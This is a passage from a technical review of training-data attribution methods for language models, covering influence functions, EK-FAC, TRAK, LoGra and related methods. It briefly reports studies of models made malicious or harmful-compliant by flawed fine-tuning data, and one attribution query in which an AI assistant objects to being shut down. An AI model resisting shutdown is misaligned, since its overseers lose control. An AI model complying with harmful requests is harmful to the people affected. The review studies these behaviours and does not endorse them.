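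A high score on CATT doesn't show that a method's influence scores predict the effects of retraining. Methods score well by finding all 50 documents that teach a fact, even though removing any one of them might change nothing. But the researchers also retrained models on FTRACE-TREX, an older benchmark of factual knowledge, after removing the documents that each method ranked highest. When they removed the most documents, switching to log-odds increased the resulting loss of accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Switching to log-odds and selecting the top tokens together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Selecting the top tokens mattered much less here, changing the loss by at most six points in either direction.

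This improvement is slightly puzzling, because the model was trained on −log p, so the factor (1 − p) was present in every training step. A plausible explanation is that the document had a large gradient while the model was still learning the fact, but attribution methods mostly use the finished model, for which that gradient has almost vanished. Log-odds would then restore part of the lost gradient.

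CATT does not test long responses such as essays, because all its queries had single-token answers. BM25, a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did well throughout because the function names and rule words were distinctive. An essay on a common theme has far fewer distinctive words to match.

### Concepts inside the model and scores from a judge

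A reader may be less interested in the words than in a trait such as flattery or malice, which can appear in endlessly many wordings. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measured the trait inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often find a direction v in the space of those lists that corresponds to a concept, for example by training a simple classifier to separate texts that have the trait from texts that lack it. The measurement is the projection of the activations a(x) onto that direction:

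φ = v · a(x)

The attribution method then uses the gradient of this projection instead of the gradient of the response's loss. In one case, a model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions attributed the answer to training data about legal terms and tax relief, whereas the concept measurement attributed it to data about criminality and conspiracy theories.

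Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained flaws such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such flawed data can make a model malicious on unrelated topics. The researchers removed the examples that each method ranked highest, fine-tuned again and had a separate language model rate the new model's answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. The concept measurement separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

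A shortcut in the same paper ignores gradients and projects each training example's activations onto v. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the gradient-based method. On a real set of assistant conversations, fine-tuning on the 5% of the data that this filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as fine-tuning on everything, and an evil rating of 0.8 instead of 2.3. But the filter sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mathematical mistakes, whose content is far from the trait. It finds training text that resembles the trait, which is useful for cleaning data but does not estimate influence.

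The concept measurement doesn't show whether the model expresses the trait, since the projection can change without changing the answer. It also assumes that v represents the same concept in the retrained model, which is reasonable when both models start from the same pretrained parameters. Two models pretrained from different random parameters can arrange their activations differently, in which case the direction would have to be found separately in each.

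One can instead measure the trait in what the model writes. Let r(x, y) be the score that a judge, human or automatic, gives to response y. The measurement is the expected score over the responses the model might give:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] = Σ p(y | x) r(x, y)

where θ stands for the parameters, the model draws y from its own probabilities, and the sum runs over all possible responses. Paraphrases with equal scores are now interchangeable. This also meets an objection from *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), that influence functions are based on changes in parameters, which need not show up as changes in behaviour. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) uses a similar average for images, the expected probability that a generated image contains a concept.

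Nobody can sum over all responses, and drawing a token is not a smooth operation that one could differentiate. But the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

gradient of J = E[r(x, y) × gradient of log p(y | x)]

This is the REINFORCE estimator from reinforcement learning, which *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives for a single score on a whole response. In practice one draws K responses and averages:

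(1/K) × Σ (r_k − b) × gradient of log p(y_k | x)

Subtracting the baseline b, such as the mean score of the other responses, usually makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. For example, suppose a model flatters the user 20% of the time, the judge scores flattery 1 and everything else 0, and a single logit controls the choice. The derivative of the expected score with respect to that logit is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Without a baseline, each flattering response contributes 0.8 and each other response contributes 0. With b = 0.2, they contribute 0.64 and 0.04. Both versions average 0.16, but the baseline reduces the variance by 44%.

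*REAL* (2026) points out that the derivation requires a score that does not depend directly on the model's parameters. The judge must therefore be fixed and separate from the model under study. If the model graded its own outputs, retraining it would also change the grader.

An expected score describes the model's general tendency on a prompt, so it cannot explain the wording of the particular response that led to the investigation. Any bias in the judge also biases the score. Sampling adds noise to that from the seeds. With 400 responses, a flattery rate of 20% has a standard error of 2 percentage points, which is too large to reveal a drop to 18%. If the behaviour occurs once in a thousand responses, most batches of 400 will contain no examples of it.

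Kowal and colleagues used the concept direction to rank the examples and used the judge only to check the retrained models. This seems sensible, because the ranking requires a clean gradient, while the check should measure what people care about.

### Facts, style, structure and combinations

A single response can contain a fact, a style, a structure and a combination of ideas, each with different sources. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) note in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that a search for matching strings may trace some facts but not the stylistic features of creative writing. They add that common knowledge, such as that grass is green, needs no attribution. An obscure fact is the easiest to attribute, because a few documents may be its only source.

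Style is a pattern across many texts. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on literary texts from Project Gutenberg. They then trained each model for one more step on the passages that an attribution method ranked highest for a generated text, and measured how much the text's probability changed. On Wikipedia, the top passage from BM25 changed it by 159% on average, while the top 20 together changed it by only 68%. On the literary texts, the change with their own method rose from 98% with one passage to 471% with 20. They conclude that stylistic influence is usually spread over many passages. The evidence is only suggestive, because the literary corpus was tiny and even randomly chosen passages changed the probability by over 40%.

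Structure, such as a numbered list of steps or an essay that answers an objection before concluding, is presumably even more widespread. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, shows how a prediction can come from the corpus as a whole. He counted which tokens followed strings in a training corpus and compared those frequencies with the predictions of models trained on it. The two matched almost perfectly for 20% of a sample that deliberately included many short and frequent strings. Deleting one of a string's n occurrences changes the frequencies after it by at most 1/n, so if a phrase occurs 10,000 times, no single occurrence can account for more than a ten-thousandth of a prediction that matches those frequencies. This method does not extend to whole responses, because strings of 20 or more tokens rarely recur except as copies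 of a longer passage.

The combination of ideas in an output may not come from any training example. A model can write a sonnet about software licences by drawing on sonnets and on text about licences, even if no training example combines the two. Removing one sonnet from the training data leaves thousands of others, but every sonnet the model writes would suffer if all of them were removed. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) found similar robustness inside networks, where no small subset of examples was critical for learning a concept.

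For style, structure and combinations, there may be no single training example with a detectable effect, whatever measurement is used. It makes more sense to measure the effect of a group of examples, such as an author's collected works or all the sonnets in the corpus.

### Credit without choosing a measurement

Counterfactual credit attribution, which Livni, Moran and colleagues defined in 2024, compares distributions of outputs instead of reducing the output to one number. A system receives a set of documents and returns a text and a list of the documents it credits. For every document that the system does not always credit, the distribution of outputs on the occasions when it leaves the document uncredited must be close to the distribution if the document had never been in the set. "Close" means that, for any set of outputs, the probability under either distribution is at most e^ε times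 the probability under the other, plus δ. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions must be identical.

Crediting everything satisfies the definition trivially, so a useful system must also credit sparingly. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (Cohen and Zhang, ICML 2026) studies two ways to build such a system. It considers documents available when the model answers, such as those in a search database, rather than training data.

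The natural approach, crediting each token properly and combining the lists, can fail even if every token meets the strictest standard. In one counterexample, the first token is "a" with probability 0.1 and "b" otherwise, whether or not the document is present. After "a", the system with the document has a 0.5 probability of writing "a" and crediting the document, and otherwise writes "b" without credit. After "b", it always writes "a" and credits the document.

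| Output | With the document | Without the document |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 5%, credited | never |
| ab | 5%, not credited | 10% |
| ba | 90%, credited | 90% |

When the system gives no credit, the output is always "ab", but "ab" would appear only 10% of the time without the document. The later decision about credit depends on the first token, so looking only at uncredited outputs skews the distribution of that token.

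The other approach adds credit to a finished model. Cohen and Zhang prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries this takes grows exponentially with the output's length L, at least on the order of 2^L ÷ (L log L). For 100 binary tokens that is about 10²⁷, up to a constant factor. Their proof hides a secret string of L random bits in a model that writes bits by tossing a fair coin. If the document is present, the bit after the secret string is biased. Finding the string by querying the model takes about 2^L tries. But a system that assigns credit correctly and sparingly would credit the document on every prompt that matches the start of the secret string, and on no others. Anyone with such a system could recover the string bit by bit, so adding the system to the model must also take exponentially many queries.

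The theorem holds under several assumptions:

- δ is zero, so even extremely rare outputs must satisfy the condition.
- Adding credit must leave the distribution of texts exactly as it was.
- The probability of crediting a document must be within less than 0.5 of the lowest that the definition permits.
- The system has only black-box access to the model, which means that it can draw tokens and ask for their probabilities but cannot look inside.

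The first assumption has odd consequences. Starting from an empty prompt, the model produces the secret string with probability 2^−L, so the document makes almost no difference to its output. Yet the definition requires that the system credit the document at a fixed rate, which can be 90%. If the document makes one already rare output ten times rarer, the system has to credit the document for 90% of all other outputs to restore that output's proper share among the uncredited ones. Cohen and Zhang themselves take this as a reason to doubt the definition.

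They leave open whether allowing a positive δ, or small changes to the texts, would remove both the oddity and the difficulty. They conjecture that the difficulty remains if the permitted changes shrink fast enough as outputs get longer. Access to the model's internals might also help, since anyone who knows the secret string in their example can assign credit easily. A worst-case theorem also does not establish that attribution is this hard for ordinary language models. Extending the definition to link individual outputs to training data would mean applying it to training and generation together, which they leave to future work.

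## How do influence functions estimate the effect without retraining?

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example by using a derivative instead of another training run. It calculates how fast the finished model would change if the example's weight in training changed slightly, then multiplies that rate by the full change in weight. The calculation requires only the trained model and its data.

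### Deriving the score

Suppose training has found the parameters θ* that minimise J, the average loss over N training examples. At a minimum, the gradient of J is zero. Now add a small extra weight ε to the loss L of one example. The minimum moves by some amount Δ, to the point where the new total gradient is zero:

gradient of J at (θ* + Δ) + ε × gradient of L at (θ* + Δ) = 0

For a small move, the gradient of J goes from zero to HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which records how quickly each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter moves. The gradient of L changes too, but ε multiplies that change, so it is a product of two small quantities and the derivation drops it. Writing g for the gradient of L at θ*, this leaves

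HΔ + εg = 0, so Δ = −ε H⁻¹g

The measurement φ changes by q · Δ, where q is the gradient of φ. Each example has a share of 1/N in the average loss, so removing one means setting ε to −1/N:

predicted change on removal = (1/N) × q · H⁻¹g

The influence score is the same number with the sign flipped, and it combines a query gradient, an inverse Hessian and a training gradient. The training gradient g measures how strongly the example pushes on each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a movement, which is smaller in directions where the loss curves steeply because the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. For example, a push of 1 moves the parameters by 0.1 in a direction with curvature 10, and by 10 in a direction with curvature 0.1. The query gradient q then converts the movement into a change in the measurement. An example scores highly if it moves the parameters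 far in a direction that strongly affects the measurement.

In the earlier example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 4, which is the θ that minimises the average of the losses ½(θ − x)². At θ = 4, the gradient of the loss for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative is 1, and q is also 1 because φ returns the parameter itself. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 10 moves the mean by −6 ÷ 4 = −1.5, while the true change is −2.

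The dropped term accounts for the whole difference. Removing the 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, which falls from 1 to 0.75, and −1.5 ÷ 0.75 = −2. The formula makes the same proportional error for the other three numbers, so it still ranks all four correctly. With N numbers, the true change is N/(N − 1) times the predicted one, so the error would be negligible for a million numbers.

To avoid multiplying by H⁻¹ for every training example, one computes q · H⁻¹ once per query and then takes its inner product with each example's gradient. Scoring another example then requires one more gradient, whereas retraining would require another run.

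### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumed that training reached a minimum, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that the change was small. The second assumption can fail even in a model with two parameters. Suppose the model predicts a × b, the right answer is 4, and the loss is ½(ab − 4)². Every pair whose product is 4 gives a perfect prediction, so the loss is flat along the curve of such pairs. At one of them, a = b = 2, the Hessian has curvatures (eigenvalues) of 8 and 0, and inverting it would mean dividing by zero.

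If training stops early, at a = b = 1, the curvatures are 3 and −1. The example's gradient lies entirely along the direction with negative curvature, which reverses the formula's prediction. The formula now predicts that extra weight on the example would lower a and b and move their product further from 4.

Large networks usually have many equally good minima, and developers stop training before reaching one, to save compute or avoid overfitting. Both are problems for the original influence function formula, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that it performs poorly in practice.

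Researchers make two repairs. The first replaces H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which treats the model's outputs as linear in the parameters near their current values and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so G has no negative curvatures. At a = b = 1 its curvatures are 2 and 0. The second repair, damping, adds a positive number λ to every curvature. With λ = 0.1 they become 2.1 and 0.1, and the matrix has an inverse. The working formula, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, lay it out in their review, is then

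predicted change on removal = (1/N) × q · (G + λI)⁻¹g

where I is the identity matrix. Damping is more than a numerical convenience. Along a flat direction the inverse is 1/λ, so halving λ doubles the predicted movement, and retraining does not determine what λ should be.

### The question that the damped formula answers

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified a procedure whose result the repaired formula does approximate. They called it the proximal Bregman response. It starts from the trained model and looks for new parameters that minimise the sum of three terms:

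- the average distance between the new model's predictions on the training inputs and the old model's predictions on them
- minus 1/N times the loss on the example to be removed
- λ/2 times the squared distance between the new and the old parameters

The "Bregman" distance in the first term is derived from the loss. For squared error, it is half the squared difference between the two predictions. The procedure makes the existing model somewhat worse on one example while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to where they were. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the damped formula is not just a patched version of the original but gives the exact influence on this response, which is the response's rate of change at ε = 0.

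For the four numbers with no damping, the response to removing the 10 is −2, the same change that retraining gives. With λ = 0.5, the response is −1.2, and the damped formula gives −1.

Bae and colleagues split the gap between the formula and retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining starts from fresh parameters, while the formula starts from the trained ones.
2. Damping holds the parameters near their old values.
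3. If training stopped early, further training changes the model whether or not anyone removes an example.
4. The formula extrapolates along a straight line.
5. Software solves the matrix equation only approximately.

Suppose training on the four numbers stopped early, with the parameter at 3.5. Finishing the training without the 3 would move the parameter to 4.33, a change of 0.83, but 0.5 of that change would have happened even with the 3 included.

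On all their neural networks, the first three parts outweighed the last two. In one test on handwritten digits, they removed 20 random training images one at a time and correlated the predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of actual change:

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the trained model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
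| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

These are Pearson correlations. The rank correlations with the response were lower for some networks, down to 0.52 for LeNet. Single retraining runs are noisy, so the first two columns probably make the formula look somewhat worse than it is, but they are no evidence that it predicts retraining.

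Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need exact retraining effects. That seems right for an engineer who wants a shortlist of suspicious examples behind one model's behaviour. The response is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether the model would have acquired a skill at all without certain documents, because it rules out large changes by construction. It is also a poor basis for payments, since the sizes of the scores depend on a λ that the researcher chose.

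### A derivation without convexity

A later result gives the formula a more direct link to training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues followed the effect of a small extra weight through every step of a training run. Let r be the shift in the current parameters per unit of extra weight on the example. In a simplified version where each step uses all the data,

new r = r − learning rate × (Hr + g)

The four-number model starts at 4, with a learning rate of 0.5 and extra weight on the 10, so H is 1 and g stays at −6. Then r goes from 0 to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and eventually 6. It stops changing when Hr = −g, which gives the influence formula, r = −H⁻¹g. Multiplying 6 by −1/4 gives −1.5 again.

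This argument doesn't require a unique minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, with real mini-batches and a non-convex loss, r approaches the influence formula plus a leftover part along the flat directions. The theorem assumes that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and that the run settles at a local minimum. It also excludes examples that push along a flat direction, for which r would keep growing. In a small regression on the strength of concrete, the correlation between the formula's predictions and those from following the whole run rose to about 0.9 late in training. The leftover part hardly affected the measurements.

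For language models, the weak point of the formula is its assumption that training has settled. If the four-number run had stopped after two steps, r would have been 4.5, and the formula's value of 6 would have been a third too high. Differentiating through the actual training run avoids this error but takes more computation.

### Shrinking the matrix: K-FAC and EK-FAC

Even the repaired formula contains a matrix, G, that is too large to store in practice. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights, so its part of G has about 67 million rows and as many columns, or 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. At four bytes per entry, storing that one layer's part would take 18 petabytes.

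An older algorithm, LiSSA, avoids constructing the matrix. It approximates the product of the inverse matrix and q through repeated corrections, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient. It often needs thousands of corrections, and it has to start again for every query.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead replaces each layer's matrix with two small ones. It relies on the fact that the derivative for the weight connecting input j to output i is a product, aⱼ × sᵢ, where aⱼ is the input's activation and sᵢ is the derivative with respect to the output. Each entry of G corresponds to a pair of weights and equals the average product of their two derivatives. K-FAC proceeds as follows.

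1. Ignore all interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own matrix.
2. Run the model on a sample of text, draw the next tokens from the model's own probabilities, and record a and s.
3. Average the products of pairs of activations to get a matrix A, here 4,096 × 4,096. Do the same with the output derivatives to get a matrix S, here 16,384 × 16,384.
4. Replace each entry of G with an entry of A times an entry of S.

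Together, the two matrices have 285 million entries, which take up about 1.1 gigabytes. Inverting the large matrix only requires inverting these two small ones. If V is the query gradient for this layer, arranged as a table with 16,384 rows and 4,096 columns, applying the inverse of the large matrix to V gives S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

The fourth step replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, which is correct only if activations and output derivatives are unrelated. Suppose a layer has a single weight and sees two equally common tokens, one with activation a = 1 and output derivative s = 3, the other with a = 3 and s = 1. The average of a²s² is 9, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of s², both of which are 5, and gets 25.

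EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one. Pairing each eigenvector of A with each eigenvector of S gives 67 million directions, one for every weight in the layer. The program measures and stores the average squared gradient along each direction. In the single-weight example, it would get the correct value, 9. To process a query, the program re-expresses the gradient in these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus λ, and converts the result back. Storage for the layer rises to 352 million numbers, about five times the number of weights.

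*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) adapted EK-FAC to language models, where a passage's gradient is the sum of contributions from its tokens. The average squared gradient of a 512-token passage would be 512 times that of one token if these contributions were independent, and 512² times if they were identical. Gradient directions related to a passage's topic are probably closer to the identical case than those related to grammar. K-FAC can't reliably distinguish the two kinds of direction, whereas EK-FAC measures the gradients of whole passages. The practical gain may be modest, since *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found no clear improvement from EK-FAC's correction and used plain K-FAC in its controlled tests.

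Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC's scores with an approximate proximal Bregman response on a model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC correlated with that response about as well as LiSSA did, and both correlated better than plain inner products of gradients. After the initial fit to a model, EK-FAC needs only a few matrix multiplications for each new query, which made it orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA over several queries.

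EK-FAC's remaining error stays constant, while LiSSA's keeps shrinking with more corrections, apart from sampling noise. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC should still be more accurate than LiSSA on large models, but their analysis assumes that EK-FAC has found the true eigenvectors, which the approximations in K-FAC don't guarantee.

ASTRA, an algorithm from Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, makes repeated corrections, as LiSSA does, but uses EK-FAC to rescale each one. Suppose the true curvatures, damping included, are 100 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Without rescaling, the corrections must be small enough to avoid overshooting in the steep direction, so each removes only 0.1% of the remaining error in the flat one. Reducing the flat direction's error to 1% of its starting value then takes about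 4,600 corrections. If EK-FAC estimates the curvatures as 80 and 0.12, dividing by these estimates puts both directions on nearly the same scale, and four corrections bring both errors below 1%.

Wang and colleagues report that ASTRA is more accurate than EK-FAC-based approximations, takes fewer iterations than unscaled corrections, and can significantly improve attribution. A better solver brings the scores closer to the values the damped formula defines, but it does not reduce the gap between the proximal Bregman response and retraining.

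### Influence functions on models of up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The query was usually a prompt with a completion, and the measurement was the completion's log-probability. They simplified EK-FAC further for the largest models. For all four models, they held fixed everything outside the multilayer-perceptron layers, including the attention layers.

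With EK-FAC in place, the bottleneck was computing gradients for the training data. Doing this for the whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat it for every query. Grosse and colleagues first narrowed the candidates with a variant of BM25, keeping the 10,000 highest-ranked training sequences. This filter discards documents that influence an answer without sharing its vocabulary, which would be the most interesting ones to find.

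Their other approach was to scan unfiltered text and compare each training gradient with many queries at once. To fit hundreds of query gradients into memory, they stored each layer's gradient as a product of two thin matrices of rank 32. This hardly changed the scores, and it reduced the storage for a 4,096 by 16,384 layer by a factor of about 100. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, which was still only a fraction of the corpus.

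In one query, an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, they included a scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Influence fell to nearly zero unless phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion.

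No single training sequence had much influence. A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence would multiply the completion's probability by e, or about 2.7. Across eight queries, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence. This fits the expectation that long answers draw on many documents, but that interpretation depends on the scores being roughly the right size.

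Grosse and colleagues never compared the scores with retraining, which would have taken too much compute. They expected influence functions to miss abrupt changes in how a model works, such as the formation of a complex internal circuit. Their results also concern pretrained models, so they can help explain how the assistant became able to produce a response, but not why fine-tuning made that response the preferred one.

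Ruis and colleagues later used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, when the models answered factual questions, documents supporting the fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring documents in only 30% to 55% of cases. Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the pretraining data, so some supporting documents may not have been scored, and those that were scored may not have caused the model's answer.

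### The dispute over language models

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* concludes that they mostly do not. The experiments fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. One fine-tuning set mixed 20 harmful examples with 230 harmless ones. The harmful data clearly had an effect, since Llama 2 complied with about 90% of new harmful requests after fine-tuning on mixed data, compared with 0.5% after fine-tuning on harmless data alone.

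Influence methods rarely ranked a harmful example first. On Llama 2, LiSSA did so in 0.3% of cases and DataInf, a fast approximation designed for LoRA, in 7.3%. A simpler method, comparing the model's internal activations, did so in 97.7%. For a response about insider trading, DataInf's top result was a request for ways to recycle paper. The influence methods did much better when half of the data was harmful, and they matched arithmetic problems of the same type nearly perfectly.

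The paper offers three explanations. The first is that damping outweighs the curvature. If the Hessian has few nonzero curvatures, the inverse of H + λI is close to I/λ, and the formula reduces to an inner product of gradients. This approximation holds along the flat directions but can be badly wrong along the curved ones. With a curvature of 10 and a λ of 0.1, the correct factor is 0.099, while I/λ gives 10. Gradients may lie mostly along the curved directions, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues found for their measurements on the concrete data.

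Still, LiSSA's results in these experiments were usually within a point of those from plain gradients, so its curvature correction evidently had little effect. The experiments are mainly evidence against comparing plain gradients, with or without a weak correction. They did not include EK-FAC, which clearly differed from plain gradients in the tests by Grosse and colleagues.

The second explanation is that fine-tuning does not reach a well-defined minimum. The methods' accuracy varied erratically during fine-tuning, while the comparison of activations stayed reliable. The lack of a well-defined minimum is a problem for the classical formula, and the proximal Bregman response avoids it only by estimating something other than the effect of retraining.

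The third is the objection that parameter changes need not affect behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful data and on harmless data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the results were completely different. But the formula multiplies the parameter change by the query gradient, so two changes of equal size can have very different effects on the measurement.

Defenders can also point to noise in retraining and to badly chosen measurements. A harder case for them is *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), in which Luo, Wang and colleagues did use EK-FAC. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured how often each declined to answer unanswerable questions. For each model, they selected the 2.5% of the fine-tuning data that scored as most helpful to this behaviour and the 2.5% that scored as most harmful to it. They then retrained with those examples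 deleted or counted twice, keeping the order of the data fixed.

These changes are the kind the formula describes, but they were far larger than the tiny changes for which it is exact. Their effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes were in the wrong direction. Varying the extra weight did not produce a regular pattern either. The measurement may explain part of the failure, since the scores concerned the log-probability of sample refusals, while the evaluation counted actual refusals.

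Luo and colleagues then kept the selected prompts but replaced their responses, either with refusals or with attempts to answer. This time, the models' behaviour shifted strongly in the intended direction, and by more than when the researchers rewrote randomly chosen examples. The ranking had evidently found prompts that matter for the behaviour, which is useful to someone planning to edit a dataset. But a rewritten example shows what its prompt could have taught the model. The scores were unreliable estimates of what the original example did teach it, which is what attribution concerns.

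## How can a whole pretraining corpus be scored?

An influence score compares the query's gradient with the gradient of each training example. The training gradients do not depend on the query, so storing them would avoid recomputing them for every query, but a billion examples would fill 16 exabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. Each gradient takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per entry.

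One can instead recompute the gradients for each new batch of queries. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2024) estimates that, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using EK-FAC to compare 256 queries with a billion tokens of text would take one A100 11,300 hours. The model's training corpus is about 15,000 times larger.

Compressing gradients makes it feasible to store them. With 65,536 numbers per gradient and two bytes per number, the gradients for a billion examples take up about 131 terabytes. Choe and colleagues quote prices of $0.03 an hour for a terabyte of storage and $4 an hour for an A100, so storing them all would cost about as much as renting one A100.

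### Random projection

Random projection compresses each gradient from a long list of numbers to a short one. Each number in the short list is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the long list, with random weights that stay the same from one gradient to the next. Inner products between the compressed gradients stay close to those between the originals.

The simplest weights are random signs. Take the gradients (3, 1) and (1, 2), whose inner product is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. With two plus signs, the weighted sums are 4 and 3, and their product is 12. With a plus and a minus, the sums are 2 and −1, and their product is −2. The other two choices of signs flip both sums, so they give the same products. Each product is far from 5, but their average is exactly 5.

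This works for lists of any length. Multiplying two random sums gives one term for each entry, in which the sign is multiplied by itself and cancels. It also gives many cross terms, in which two unrelated signs are multiplied and average to zero. Each product therefore equals the dot product on average, and averaging k of them reduces the error. For two nearly perpendicular gradients of length 1, the standard error is about 1/√k, however many parameters the model has.

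With k = 65,536, the standard error is 0.004. That hardly matters for a document whose true inner product with the query is 0.3. But among a billion unrelated documents, a few would score about six standard errors, or 0.023, by chance, and a document with a true value of 0.01 would be hard to tell apart from them. The error also grows in proportion to the gradients' lengths, so documents with long gradients get noisier scores.

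### TRAK

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, does the whole influence calculation on projected gradients.

1. Approximate the log-odds of the right answer by a linear function of the parameters near their trained values. The network then becomes a logistic regression in which each example's gradient serves as its input features.
2. Project the gradients to k numbers each.
3. Apply a standard formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression.
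4. Average the results over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. This smooths out differences between seeds and copes better with duplicates.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, so that the smallest scores, which are probably noise, become exactly zero.

Write φ for a projected gradient. After dropping two terms that made little difference in practice, Park and colleagues arrive at

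score = φ(query) · C⁻¹φ(example) × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the example's right answer, and C is the projected covariance, the sum of the products φᵢφⱼ over all training examples. C replaces the Hessian. With k = 65,536, C has 4.3 billion entries, few enough to store and invert.

The correction lowers the weight of directions that most training examples share. Suppose each projected gradient has two entries, and over the training set the squares of the first entry add up to 100 and those of the second to 1. For a query (1, 1), a plain inner product gives the example (2, 0) a score of 2 and (0, 1) a score of 1. Dividing by the covariance changes these scores to 0.02 and 1, which reverses the ranking because (2, 0) lies along the direction that much of the training set shares.

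On image classifiers and a small fine-tuned language model, TRAK reached about the same LDS as datamodels with over 100 times less computation on average. Few people can pretrain several large language models for the fourth step, but saved checkpoints from a single run can replace them. The projection is a bigger obstacle, because for 8 billion parameters and only 4,096 outputs, the matrix of random weights would take up 128 terabytes. TRAK's software avoids storing the matrix, but Choe and colleagues still ran out of memory when they tried TRAK on models with over a billion parameters.

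### Projecting without the full gradient

Choe and colleagues propose LoGra, which, like K-FAC, uses the fact that each token's gradient is made up of products of input activations and output derivatives. LoGra projects the activations and the output derivatives separately, each with a small matrix, then multiplies the two shortened lists and sums the results over the tokens. This gives the same result as projecting the full gradient with a matrix built from the two small ones.

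For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, LoGra might shorten each list to 64 numbers, which leaves 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers for the layer without ever forming the full gradient. The two projection matrices have 1.3 million entries in total, whereas a single matrix for the layer's 67 million weights would have 275 billion.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one A100 processed 4,696 tokens per second, so preparing the store for a billion tokens would take about 59 hours. The store took up 3.5 terabytes. Comparing queries with training examples was then almost 6,500 times faster than with EK-FAC, which cuts the 11,300 hours to less than two. In tests that removed data and retrained small models, including GPT-2, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly better than the other methods tried. For Llama, Choe and colleagues only inspected the results. For an answer about manipulating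 dreams, LoGra retrieved an article on inducing lucid dreams. For a weaker model's answers, it more often retrieved text with no visible connection.

*GraSS* (2025) instead reduces the arithmetic by using a sparse projection, in which each gradient entry contributes to only a few of the k sums rather than all of them, as in a dense projection. It also discards most of the entries before projecting. The table compares these options for TRAK on a small image classifier, with k = 8,192.

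| Compression | LDS | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Dense projection (a fast version) | 0.475 | 81.9 s |
| Sparse projection | 0.475 | 17.5 s |
| Keep a random subset of entries, then sparse projection | 0.455 | 0.40 s |
| Keep a chosen subset of entries, then sparse projection | 0.458 | 0.29 s |
| Keep 8,192 random entries, no projection | 0.424 | 0.13 s |

Discarding gradient entries works surprisingly well, presumably because the gradient spreads the same information over many parameters. It cut the time by over 99% and lowered LDS by about 0.02. It might work less well for large language models, which have to store many more facts.

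### TrackStar and the 160-billion-token corpus

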